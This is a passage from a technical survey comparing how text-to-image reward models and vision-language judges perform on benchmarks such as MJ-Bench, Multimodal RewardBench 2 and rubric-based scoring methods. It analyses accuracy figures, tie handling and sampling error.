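| 0 to 10 | 28.4% | 63.0% |
| Five verbal steps | 28.2% | 56.0% |

The open judges do better when they rate in words than on a scale from 0 to 5, but they do just as well on a scale from 0 to 10 as in words. The closed judges do worse in words than on either numerical scale. The results therefore support a much narrower claim than the one in the abstract.

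Image order matters far more for some judges. Qwen-VL-Chat got 31.1% on alignment when the better image came first and 73.0% when it came second. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 got 75.8% when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. The 75.8% also appears as InternVL's result on the scale from 0 to 10, which makes that scale look a little better than it is. Image order can't affect scorers that rate each image separately.

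In the NeurIPS version of the suite, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) add two parts, composition and visualization, and repeat the main conclusions, including the one about words.

### LLaVA-Reward on MJ-Bench

LLaVA-Reward is a later scorer built on a vision-language model. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small set of added weights for each type of fault. They trained the alignment and quality versions on ImageReward's annotations, and the safety version on 8,100 labels of images as safe or unsafe. The larger model, with about 8 billion parameters, scores 67.5% on alignment, 93.6% on safety and 94.3% on quality when ties are dropped. Counting ties as wrong lowers the safety score to 59.2% and leaves the other two unchanged.

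The main reason the older scorers fail on safety is probably that nobody trained them to penalise unsafe images. Chen and colleagues attribute the judges' advantage on safety to stronger reasoning, but LLaVA-Reward writes no reasoning and still comes close to the best closed judges after training on a modest number of safety labels.

Progress on alignment is smaller than it looks. Zhou and colleagues report an improvement over ImageReward of about 31% to 43%, which roughly matches the relative gains when ties count as wrong. With ties dropped, the larger model is only 2.8 points ahead of ImageReward on alignment and still behind HPSv2.1. It has a 12.5-point lead on quality, so the newer base model does seem to help there. Zhou and colleagues also removed training prompts that were too similar to those in MJ-Bench's alignment part, a precaution not taken for the older scorers.

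The tie rule can heavily penalize a model that does well on another test. ImageGuard, a safety judge included for comparison, reaches an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 84.1 on a separate set of safe and unsafe images. It scores 0% on MJ-Bench's safety pairs because it gave both images in every pair the same verdict, which the rule counts as an error.

### GenAI-Bench (votes): ties as answers

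Jiang, Ku and colleagues (*GenAI Arena*, 2024) took their labels from a public voting site. A user types a prompt, sees images from two anonymous generators and votes that the left is better, the right is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site uses the votes to rank generators, and GenAI-Bench (votes) reuses them to test judges. A safety filter cut 4,300 image votes to 1,700, mostly by removing sexual prompts, so the suite leaves out a large part of what users asked for.

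Only one user voted on each pair, and no panel confirmed the vote. Jiang and colleagues reviewed a sample of the votes themselves, including votes on video and image editing. They judged 76% of the 303 usable votes clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 7% wrong.

A judge's answer counts as correct only if it matches the user's vote exactly, and "both good" and "both bad" are treated as different votes. On images, random guessing scores 25.4%, GPT-4o 45.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 44.7%. With 1,700 votes, the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro is too small to show that either model is better.

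These rules are awkward for a scorer. Suppose a quarter of the votes are ties of either kind:

| Method | Accuracy with ties kept |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the four answers | 25% |
| Coin flip between the two images | 37.5% |
| Scorer that is right on 68% of untied pairs and never ties | 51% |
| Perfect scorer that never ties | 75% |

A threshold on the score gap could identify ties, but it couldn't show whether both images are good or both are bad. That distinction requires a given score to mean the same level of quality for every prompt, which Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee.

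The third row is close to HPSv2's result in the UnifiedReward paper by Wang and colleagues, where PickScore trails HPSv2 with ties dropped but leads with ties counted. If neither scorer ever predicted a tie, HPSv2's figures would imply that 25% of votes were ties, and PickScore's figures would imply 21%. Both percentages can't be right for the same votes, so at least one scorer probably got credit for predicting ties. PickScore's lead with ties counted may therefore reflect how its threshold was set more than which images it scored higher.

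### Omni-RewardBench: the criterion as part of the question

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) criticize ordinary preference data for building one fixed idea of "better" into a model. Each item in their suite has a prompt, two outputs and a criterion in free text. The same pair can appear with several criteria, and the right answer may change because one image could be more realistic while the other follows the prompt more closely.

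The suite has 3,725 items covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Its image prompts and pictures, which came from 27 generators, were taken from HPDv2 and the annotation company Rapidata. Annotators wrote the criteria, and three of them independently labelled each item as a win for one side or a tie. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting labels.

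A scorer that sees only the prompt ought to struggle here, since it has to give the same answer whatever the criterion. Yet HPSv2 has the highest accuracy of all the models on the image task, both with ties dropped and with ties kept:

| Model | Ties dropped | Ties kept as a third answer |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 73.7% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71.4% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8% | 61.7% |
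| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 59.3% |
| PickScore | 69.6% | 60.1% |
| UnifiedReward | 68.9% | 59.7% |

If HPSv2 saw only the prompts and not the criteria, then a ranking of the images that ignores the criteria agrees with at least 73.7% of the untied labels. The image that is better overall would therefore usually win on the specific criterion too.

An experiment with the researchers' own scorer also suggests that the image task is a poor test of whether a model can follow a criterion. Training the scorer on examples with written criteria, in addition to ordinary preferences, raised its accuracy over all nine tasks from 58.7% to 65.4%, but its accuracy on images fell from 59.1% to 58.4%.

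HPSv2's lead is also uncertain, because some of the images come from the dataset behind HPSv2 and the image task is small. The published percentages are consistent with 509 items, including 68 ties. On those counts, HPSv2 leads PickScore by 18 items. This lead exceeds sampling error only if the two scorers disagree on fewer than about 84 of the 441 untied items.

For scorers, Jin and colleagues use whichever tie threshold gives the highest accuracy on the test set itself, which favors the scorers. On those item counts, HPSv2 gets 325 right with or without ties, so even the best threshold gave it no net gain. Small gaps in its scores evidently predict poorly when people see no difference.

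### Suites built on ratings

In other suites, people rate single images. For *GenAI-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024), professional designers wrote 1,600 prompts, about half of which require counting, comparison, negation or similar reasoning. Six generators made an image for each prompt, and three annotators rated how well it matched the description from 1 to 5. This suite, GenAI-Bench (ratings), is unrelated to the suite of the same name built from votes. An earlier study, *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), covered 527 of the prompts.

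The annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They rated only how well the output matched the prompt, so an ugly but accurate image could get a 5.

TIFA160 is a smaller set of the same type, in which Li and colleagues count 2,400 ratings. EvalMuse-40K has annotations of both the overall match and finer details. Jin and colleagues trained their own scorer on 2,944 preference pairs from it, so it has been used for training as well as testing.

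Ratings make it possible to compare images made for different prompts, which preference pairs do not. A correlation between scores and ratings shows whether a high score means a good match regardless of the prompt. Take two prompts with two images each (the numbers are invented):

| Image | Human rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, image A | 2 | 5 |
| Prompt 1, image B | 3 | 6 |
| Prompt 2, image C | 4 | 1 |
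| Prompt 2, image D | 5 | 2 |

The scorer puts the better image first for both prompts, so its ordinary pairwise accuracy is 100%. But it gives higher scores to every image made for prompt 1, and the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is −0.76. Such a scorer would be fine for choosing the best of several images for one prompt but useless for flagging bad images among images from different prompts.

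Li and colleagues also report a "pairwise accuracy", which they describe as covering all pairs of items in the dataset, with ties as a third answer. The dataset has 9,600 images, and only about one pair in 1,900 consists of two images made from the same prompt. This measure is therefore very different from pairwise accuracy on Pick-a-Pic, and its chance level is not 50%.

| Method | Pearson correlation | Accuracy over all pairs |
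|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.50 | 64.1% |
| PickScore | 0.35 | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | 0.35 | 56.6% |
| CLIP | 0.16 | 50.8% |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 49.6% |

VQAScore uses no preference data. Its score is the probability that a question-answering model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. This question fits what the annotators rated, and a "Yes" can mean much the same thing for any prompt. HPSv2 ranks below plain CLIP, perhaps because its training labels put attractiveness ahead of matching the prompt.

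All three preference-trained scorers do worst on prompts with negation, such as one for a bookshelf with no books. Their accuracies on these prompts are 44% to 48%, compared with 58.3% for VQAScore and 64.0% for VQAScore with GPT-4o as the question-answering model.

### The same three scorers across the suites

The table shows results for the three scorers that appear most often. The MJ-Bench rows are for HPSv2.1, and a dash means the source used here has no figure.

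| Test | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ-Bench alignment, ties dropped | 64.7 | 64.6 | **70.1** |
| MJ-Bench alignment, ties wrong | 50.9 | **58.8** | 47.3 |
| MJ-Bench safety, ties dropped | 38.7 | **42.2** | 41.3 |
| MJ-Bench quality, ties dropped | 81.8 | 89.6 | **93.5** |
| GenAI-Bench (votes), ties dropped | – | 67.2 | **68.4** |
| Omni-RewardBench images, ties dropped | – | 69.6 | **73.7** |
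| GenAI-Bench (ratings), all pairs | 56.6 | **57.1** | 49.6 |
| TIFA160, all pairs | **67.3** | 59.4 | 55.2 |

PickScore and HPSv2 each beat the other in four of the eight rows. The ranking of the three scorers on MJ-Bench quality is reversed on TIFA160. HPSv2 does well when people judge which image looks better, and badly when they rate only how well an image matches the prompt. ImageReward, the weakest of the main scorers on most preference test sets, is the best of the three on TIFA160.

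The type of fault tested doesn't fully explain the rankings. HPSv2 ranks first on MJ-Bench's alignment part (with ties dropped) but last on the two rating suites, although all three test how well images match their prompts. MJ-Bench uses a newer version of HPSv2 and includes pairs from the source of HPSv2's training data. It also compares only images made for the same prompt, whereas nearly all the pairs in GenAI-Bench (ratings) compare images made for different prompts. Researchers could use the existing ratings to test how much this last difference matters, because six images for each of 1,600 prompts make 24,000 same-prompt pairs. HPSv2 might do much better on those pairs.

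## Expert comparisons of recent generators: Multimodal RewardBench 2

The generators in HPDv3, the newest of the scorers' own test sets, range from GLIDE to FLUX.1 dev, which came out in 2024. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) tests scorers and judges on images from later systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Imagen 4, with labels from professional annotators. It first came out in December 2025 and was presented at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Only one of its four parts, the 1,000 text-to-image pairs, matches the main scorers' task. The other three, also with 1,000 pairs each, cover image editing, answers that mix text and images, and reasoning about pictures.

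### From prompts to 1,000 pairs

The prompts come from the test portions of five existing benchmarks. EvalMuse and OneIG-Bench supply two thirds of the final pairs. The rest come from R2I-Bench (prompts that require reasoning), WISE (prompts that require world knowledge) and RealUnify (a test of models that both interpret and generate images). Eight generators made the images: GPT-Image-1, Imagen 3, Imagen 4, Imagen 4 Ultra, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

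Before any person saw the pairs, Hu and colleagues had nine models judge them: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model judged every pair twice, with the images in opposite orders, giving 18 votes per pair. A pair was discarded as too easy if at least 90% of the votes, meaning 17 or 18, went to the same image. A model that picks the first image in both orders votes once for each image, so two such models are enough to keep a pair in. The filter therefore removes only pairs that are easy even for the weakest of the nine, such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

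Three annotators then looked at each remaining pair without knowing which generator made which image. They worked through the company Surge AI for $85 an hour. They first rated each image for faithfulness to the prompt, overall quality and the correctness of any text in it, then gave an overall preference between the two. The paper describes the preference scale as having seven points, but the instructions list six answers, from "B is significantly better" to "A is significantly better". The two middle answers begin with "unsure" and count as ties.

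Hu and colleagues removed a pair if the highest and lowest ratings were more than four points apart, if the average rating was between 3 and 4, or if the majority vote was a tie. A pair rated 1, 5 and 5 would be removed because its average is 3.67, even though two of the three annotators preferred image A. Ratings of 2, 6 and 6 average 4.67, so that pair would be kept although one annotator clearly disagreed. Annotators labelled about 5,900 pairs in the three parts that used this procedure, and 3,000 remained after filtering.

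On the text-to-image pairs that remained after filtering, annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time, not counting ties. This is much higher than the 65.3% for ImageReward's test set and 78.1% for HPSv2's, but these pairs were chosen because people agreed on them. With agreement this high, label noise can explain very little of a low score on this suite. The figure doesn't show that people would agree on 95% of unfiltered pairs from these generators, and the gap between the best judge's score and 95.3% overstates how far judges are behind people on ordinary pairs.

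### Accuracies and sampling error

Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and both answers count. A judge that always picks the first image therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing. The human labels contain no ties, so a tied answer is always wrong. The intervals below use the standard error for 1,000 independent pairs. They may be slightly too narrow, since one prompt can appear in more than one pair.

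| Model | Type | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Plain CLIP | 51.0% | 47.9–54.1 |
| ImageReward | Scorer | 54.0% | 50.9–57.1 |
| HPSv2 | Scorer | 54.7% | 51.6–57.8 |
| VQAScore | Question-answering model | 58.3% | 55.2–61.4 |
| PickScore | Scorer | 58.6% | 55.5–61.7 |
| UnifiedReward | Between scorer and judge | 59.8% | 56.8–62.8 |
| HPSv3 | Scorer | 60.2% | 57.2–63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Judge | 50.4% | 47.3–53.5 |
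| Qwen3-VL-8B | Judge | 59.4% | 56.4–62.4 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 60.3% | 57.3–63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Judge | 64.1% | 61.1–67.1 |
| GPT-5 | Judge | 70.5% | 67.7–73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 70.5% | 67.7–73.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Judge | 74.4% | 71.7–77.1 |

CLIPScore and Qwen2.5-VL-7B do no better than guessing. ImageReward and HPSv2 are only just above it, and nothing separates the two.

HPSv3, UnifiedReward and PickScore perform about equally well. HPSv3 leads PickScore by 16 of the 1,000 pairs, which would exceed sampling error only if the two disagreed on fewer than 67. The newer text-to-image scorers are far better than ImageReward and HPSv2 but not PickScore, which dates from the same year as those two, so Hu and colleagues' claim that newer reward models are far better than older ones is only partly true of these scorers. PickScore's lead of 46 pairs over ImageReward does exceed sampling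 error. It would do so even if the two disagreed on 550 pairs, and scorers with unrelated errors would disagree on about 490.

GPT-5 is ten points ahead of HPSv3, a gap far larger than sampling error. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 39 pairs over GPT-5 is very probably real, because two strong judges tend to fail on the same hard cases. Qwen3-VL-32B also leads HPSv3 by 39 pairs, but this lead is less certain because a judge and a scorer this weak could easily disagree on 400 pairs or more. GPT-4o, for years a standard automatic evaluator, is level with HPSv3.

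The judges' errors are mostly systematic. Hu and colleagues asked each judge each question nine times and took the majority answer. This raised the scores of GPT-5, GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models by only about one point on average across the suite's four parts, and it did not improve the Qwen3-VL models' scores.

Three later papers each report another run of the scorers on these pairs: *PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) and *VIEScore2* (2026).

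| Scorer | Hu and colleagues | Lai and colleagues | Kao and colleagues | *VIEScore2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 54.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 | 55.0 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| PickScore | 58.6 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 59.4 | – |

These scorers rank in the same order every time, and none moves by more than 1.7 points. Because every run uses the same pairs, this agreement doesn't measure sampling error, but it does rule out a faulty run as the reason for the low figures. VQAScore varies more, from 58.3% in the original run, which used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the question-answering model, to 53.7% in *VIEScore2*, which may have used a different one.

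The judges had an advantage over the scorers because their instructions list criteria close to the ones the annotators used, beginning with faithfulness to the prompt, while scorers apply whatever standard they learned in training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) has since used the same instructions, word for word, to compare trained generators with their untrained versions on 1,000 prompts.

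They trained one version of the generator FLUX.2 on PickScore alone and another on their own scorer. Which version did better depended on the judge. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the PickScore version won 46.1% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2, and the other version won 50.7%. With GPT-5.4 and the same prompt, the figures were 51.7% and 41.7%.

### Pairs from one generator

In one of the suite's example pairs, GPT-Image-1 beat FLUX because the FLUX image did not show the railway underpass that the prompt asked for. A judge could get this pair right just by recognising the better generator, since GPT-Image-1's images won 60.4% of their comparisons across the text-to-image part and FLUX's won 36.8%. Recognising the generator doesn't help with another example pair, in which both images come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the annotators rejected the one that showed too few people.

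Hu and colleagues report that 57.4% of pairs are same-generator pairs, and the text-to-image results imply about the same share for that part alone. They give separate accuracies for the five best judges:

| Judge | Same generator | Different generators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% | 9.8 |
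| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% | 11.9 |

With about 574 same-generator and 426 different-generator pairs, each gap has a margin of error of five to six points. All five gaps except Gemini 2.5 Pro's are larger than that. The gap also appears for every top judge in image editing and in mixed text and images, so it isn't due to chance in these 1,000 pairs.

The gap could arise without the model recognising generators, because two images from one generator are usually closer in quality and so harder to rank. Whatever the cause, Gemini 3 Pro would score about 80% on a suite without same-generator pairs, such as HPDv2, and about 70% on one made up only of such pairs. The 70% figure is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, where all N images come from one generator. Hu and colleagues also tried this use directly.

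There is no such breakdown for the scorers, which is a pity, because it could account for much of their weakness. Suppose a scorer is at chance on same-generator pairs. To reach PickScore's 58.6% overall, it would need

(58.6 − 0.574 × 50) / 0.426 = 70.2%

on the different-generator pairs. HPSv3 would need 73.9%. Those are ordinary results for these two scorers on older test sets. Chance on same-generator pairs is an extreme assumption, though, and ImageReward would need only 59.4% on the other pairs, so the mix of pairs can't be the whole story for every scorer.

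### Differences between prompt sources

The supplement to the suite breaks the judges' results down by prompt source, and Kao and colleagues do the same for the scorers.

| Source (pairs) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalMuse (390) | 57.2 | 54.0 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| OneIG-Bench (278) | 54.3 | 60.4 | 68.3 | 73.2 | 74.5 |
| R2I-Bench (128) | 67.2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
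| WISE (111) | 57.7 | 56.7 | 59.0 | 66.2 | 71.2 |
| RealUnify (93) | 53.8 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 78.5 | 80.1 |

The three small sources have margins of error of about eight to ten points, so most of the differences in this table are weak evidence. Hu and colleagues write that WISE consistently has the lowest scores, between 47% and 66%. But it is the lowest source for only 12 of the 16 judges in their table, and Gemini 3 Pro's 71.2% is above that range. They may have written this before adding Gemini 3 Pro, since the conference abstract of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* still names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the top judges. WISE prompts often leave the object unnamed, and the generator has to work out what it is. A judge therefore has to know the answer as well as see the picture, so it makes sense that weaker judges struggle.

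The scorers do unexpectedly well on R2I-Bench. Its prompts require reasoning, which a CLIP model should be bad at, yet PickScore gets 67.2% and HPSv3 68.0%, both higher than Qwen3-VL-32B. HPSv3 gets only 54.0% on EvalMuse, whose prompts are more ordinary. That 14-point difference exceeds its 9.5-point margin of error, but some of it is probably luck, since it was picked out as the most striking contrast in a table of many results. ImageReward and HPSv2 also do better on R2I-Bench than on EvalMuse, by 7.6 and 12.3 points. Perhaps generators that fail at the reasoning in a prompt also produce visibly worse images, so a scorer could pick the right image by its visual quality alone, but the figures can't confirm this.

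### What discarding the easy pairs does

The accuracies on this suite are low partly by design, because three of its parts used a filter that discarded pairs on which nine judges nearly all agreed, and most of those pairs were easy. The researchers compared the judges' consensus with human labels on about 400 pairs from these parts. For text-to-image, the consensus matched the human choice on 88.1% of the discarded pairs and 66.4% of the kept ones. Lai and colleagues found nearly the same rate for posters as for the discarded pairs. When three judges agreed in both orders, their choice matched that of at least three of four experts in 87.2% of cases.

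This hurts the members of the panel unequally. On the discarded pairs the nine judges gave almost the same answers, so each of them was right about 88% of the time, including the weakest. Suppose the filter removed a quarter of all candidates (an invented share). Putting those pairs back would change two of the results like this:

| Judge | Kept pairs only | With the discarded quarter |
|---|---|---|
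| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 74.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gains nine points and GPT-5 about four. The filter kept pairs that Qwen2.5-VL-7B or other panel members judged inconsistently, so Qwen's chance-level score doesn't mean it is useless on ordinary pairs.

Hu and colleagues also credit preference training with large gains. Their main example is UnifiedReward's 9.4-point lead over the Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge, which had no preference training. The filter probably inflates this lead, because the Qwen judge is a panel member and UnifiedReward is not. VQAScore, which also runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B without preference training, reaches 58.3%. UnifiedReward leads it by 1.5 points, which is within sampling error.

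The paper also lists HPSv3 as a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model, but Ma and colleagues built it on Qwen2-VL. It lists ImageReward as a CLIP model, but ImageReward uses BLIP. The suite's clearest evidence that preference training helps is therefore PickScore's 7.6-point lead over CLIPScore, although the two may use CLIP models of different sizes.

The nine-judge filter may favor models outside the panel, because it removed pairs that panel members had mostly answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not on the panel, would probably have got most of those pairs right too, but the less a judge resembles the panel, the fewer pairs it loses that it would have answered correctly. Its four-point lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be partly an effect of the filter. The reasoning part of the suite offers a rough check, because Hu and colleagues built it from questions with known answers instead of using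 the filter. Gemini 3 Pro leads by more there, with 79.5% against 70.2% for GPT-5 and 66.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a different task, but the result makes it less likely that the filter created the four-point lead.

For the scorers, the filter's effect is harder to see, since none of them voted. A pair that nine judges find obvious is presumably easier than average for PickScore too, so some of its fall on this suite must be due to selection. The best way to judge how much is to see what happened to judges and scorers on a test set without such a filter. HPDv3 is a good candidate, because its pairs are also ones on which people largely agreed. Kao and colleagues give results on both:

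| Model | Preference training | HPDv3 | This suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Yes | 58.6 | 53.0 | −5.6 |
| PickScore | Yes | 65.6 | 57.4 | −8.2 |
| HPSv2 | Yes | 65.3 | 54.6 | −10.7 |
| HPSv3 | Yes, including HPDv3 | 74.0 | 59.4 | −14.6 |
| CLIPScore | No | 48.6 | 52.6 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 60.4 | 59.4 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | No | 62.6 | 64.1 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 65.6 | 70.8 | +5.2 |

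(Their table seems to have swapped the HPDv3 figures of PickScore and HPSv2, which differ by only 0.3 points. The figures here follow the HPSv3 paper.)

The selection of hard pairs is unlikely to explain why scorers trail judges on this suite, although it does lower the absolute figures. Discarding pairs that judges find easy should lower judges' accuracy most, yet the three judges hold steady or improve while all four scorers drop. PickScore and Gemini 3 Flash are tied at 65.6% on HPDv3 but are 13 points apart here. None of the three judges in the table was on the panel, so the comparison is weaker evidence about GPT-5 or GPT-4o. It also doesn't show how much of the scorers' drop comes from the large share of same-generator pairs.

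### Are old generators to blame?

Hu and colleagues suggest distribution shift as one plausible explanation for the scorers' results. Several scorers learned from images made in the era of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and may be less accurate on images from more capable systems. The table above is consistent with some kind of shift, because the models with preference training lost accuracy and the models without it mostly did not. Part of what the scorers learned from their training pairs therefore doesn't carry over. But the prompts, annotators and instructions changed along with the generators, so the table can't isolate the effect of the newer images.

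The age of the training images doesn't seem to be the main problem. HPSv3 was trained on images from much newer generators than PickScore was, but it leads by only 0.9 to 2.0 points in the three runs that include both.

Lai and colleagues provide a stronger test. They trained a scorer on 100,000 pairs from HPDv3 and 70,000 pairs of posters made by three 2025 generators, Seedream 3.0, Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image-Lightning. The scorer gets 60.5% on this suite, against 58.5% for HPSv3 in the same run. A fuller version, which writes an analysis of the image before scoring it, gets 59.6%. On a test set of posters from the same three generators, the fuller version gets 86.0% and HPSv3 gets 41.2%. Newer training images therefore made a large difference on posters but almost none on this suite. However, the new pairs were all posters, and a panel of automated judges labeled them instead of people.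 A large set of human comparisons of everyday images from 2025 generators might help more.

The results by prompt source also fit poorly with the explanation. The same eight generators supplied the images for all five sources, yet PickScore's accuracy ranges from 53.8% to 67.2% across them. It does about as well on R2I-Bench as on HPDv3.

Scorers rate one image at a time, while a judge sees both, but this does not explain the scorers' lower accuracy. When Kao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rate each image separately, its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 62.1%, counting each tie as half correct. Most of this loss came from ties. The model gave both images the same rating in about half the pairs and was right on about 75% of the rest. In *VIEScore2*, GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, got 61.4% when tested the same way, hardly better than HPSv3. It tied or gave an unreadable answer on 344 pairs and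 was right on 67% of the rest. When Kao and colleagues added written criteria that produce finer scores, Gemini 3 Flash got 71.4% without seeing the two images together.

General ability seems to matter more than the age of the training images. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters score similarly with or without preference data. VQAScore and the Qwen3-VL-8B judge, which have none, get 58.3% and 59.4%, while HPSv3 gets 60.2% and the scorer with 2025 posters gets 60.5%. The models that do much better are all larger general-purpose ones. Larger models don't always do better, though. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gets 62.0%, two points less than the 32-billion version, and PickScore, which uses a much smaller CLIP, matches the 7-billion models. PickScore's preference data evidently still helps it judge recent images.

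The annotators' criteria may be another cause, but they don't explain the ranking either. The annotators here rated faithfulness to the prompt before anything else, whereas those for HPSv2, one of the two weakest scorers, were told to put attractiveness first. But the other weakest scorer, ImageReward, did best of the older scorers on TIFA160, where people rated only how well images matched the prompt.

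The suite's public pairs would allow a much more direct test of the old-generator explanation. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is closer than GPT-Image-1 to the images PickScore was trained on. If that explanation is right, PickScore should be more accurate on pairs of two Stable Diffusion 3.5 images than on pairs of two GPT-Image-1 images. Using only same-generator pairs would also keep PickScore from gaining accuracy by recognising the better generator. With about 574 such pairs across eight generators, each generator would have only about 70, enough to detect a 20-point difference in accuracy but not a five-point one.

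## Written criteria and reasoning compared with a single learned score

A scorer returns a number without explaining it. Several groups have tried to improve on this by having a model write down the criteria it will use to mark an image before it chooses, usually as a list called a rubric. Judges beat scorers on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but the best judges are also far larger models, so the fairest test of written criteria is to compare the same model with and without a rubric.

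### One prompt worked through a rubric

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small vision-language models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to write a new rubric for every prompt. Each model picks three to five criteria, gives them weights that add up to 100%, and scores the two images being compared from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The image with the higher weighted total wins.

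One of their examples is a prompt for a cranberry bog flooded for harvest, with visible red berries and geese flying in a V:

| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B | Reason for B's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 30% | 4 | 2 | Geese not in a clear V, water drawn as stripes |
| Realism and detail | 30% | 4 | 1 | Repetitive berries, distorted wings |
| Composition | 20% | 4 | 1 | Flat, with jarring stripes |
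| Logic | 20% | 4 | 0 | Stripes impossible in a flooded bog, geese walking on water |
| Weighted total | | 4.00 | 1.10 | |

A reader can check every mark, which a single score doesn't allow. The marks also show that the model penalized image B for the same stripes under three criteria, although its instructions ask for criteria that each cover one distinct aspect.

Image A would win in this example under any weights, because it is better on every criterion. The weights matter when the criteria conflict. For another pair, from the training prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot", image A scores higher for theme (4 to 2), but image B scores higher for camera angle (4 to 1) and for avoiding structural faults (1 to 0). With weights of 30%, 40% and 30% respectively, B wins by 2.5 to 1.6. If theme counted for more than half and the other two criteria split the rest equally, A would win.

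Kan and colleagues trained a small model on 31,835 preference pairs from HPDv3, EvalMuse-40K and a third public dataset, plus new images that three experts rated. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each pair with its human label, and it generated a rubric and marks that led to that label. The small model learned to imitate these rubrics and marks on about half the pairs. On the other half, it was trained to mark images using a fixed rubric, with a reward that depended on matching Gemini's marks on each criterion. In one attempt at the writer prompt, the model chose the correct image, B, but also gave B the higher mark for theme, and received a reward of 0.63 out of 1.

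### One rubric for every prompt

Two other methods leave the model's weights alone and draw a single rubric from a few labelled pairs.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a list of written criteria from as few as 100 preference pairs, taken from a collection of GPT-4o images. For each pair, a model writes five candidate rubrics explaining why the preferred image is better. A second call checks whether each candidate reproduces the labelled choice. Candidates that fail go through up to five revisions, and fewer than 4% are discarded. A language model then merges the remaining rubrics into one list, which the judge receives along with the prompt and both images.

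The judge gets the same merged list of these rubrics for every prompt, although the abstract calls them prompt-specific. The list printed in the paper has ten themes, including lighting, texture, anatomy and legible text. None of them covers whether the image contains what the prompt requested.

The second method is AutoRubric-T2I, for which Kao and colleagues used 256 pairs from either HPDv3 or Pick-a-Pic. Gemini 3 Flash explains the human choices and turns the explanations into general rules. A judge then looks at one image at a time and answers yes or no to each rule. The probability of "yes" to rule j is s_j, and the image's score is a weighted sum:

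score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights come from minimising

−Σ log P(preferred image beats the other) + λ Σ |w_j|

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss used to train ImageReward. The second is a penalty proportional to the total weight, which pushes the weights of redundant or unhelpful rules to zero. The method keeps at most about 20 rules with positive weights, finds pairs that they still rank incorrectly, and has Gemini write new rules to address those errors. This repeats for ten rounds, and a separate set of pairs is used to choose which round's rules to use.

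AutoRubric-T2I scores images with readable, weighted rules, so the weights show what it rewards. Among the rules fitted to HPDv3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the rule for sophisticated lighting and atmosphere has the largest weight, 1.52. The three rules about including the requested subjects and objects have weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, so failing all three lowers the score less than half as much as failing the lighting rule.

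### How much the criteria add

Each cell gives the model's accuracy in percent, first without a rubric and then with one. For AutoRubric-T2I, the first figure is for a judge that sees both images together.

| Method | Model | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Second outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6 → 62.7 | HPDv3: 67.2 → 70.2 |
| | GPT-5 | 70.5 → 74.7 | HPDv3: 72.4 → 76.1 |
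| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1 → 78.9 | HPDv3: 76.6 → 78.3 |
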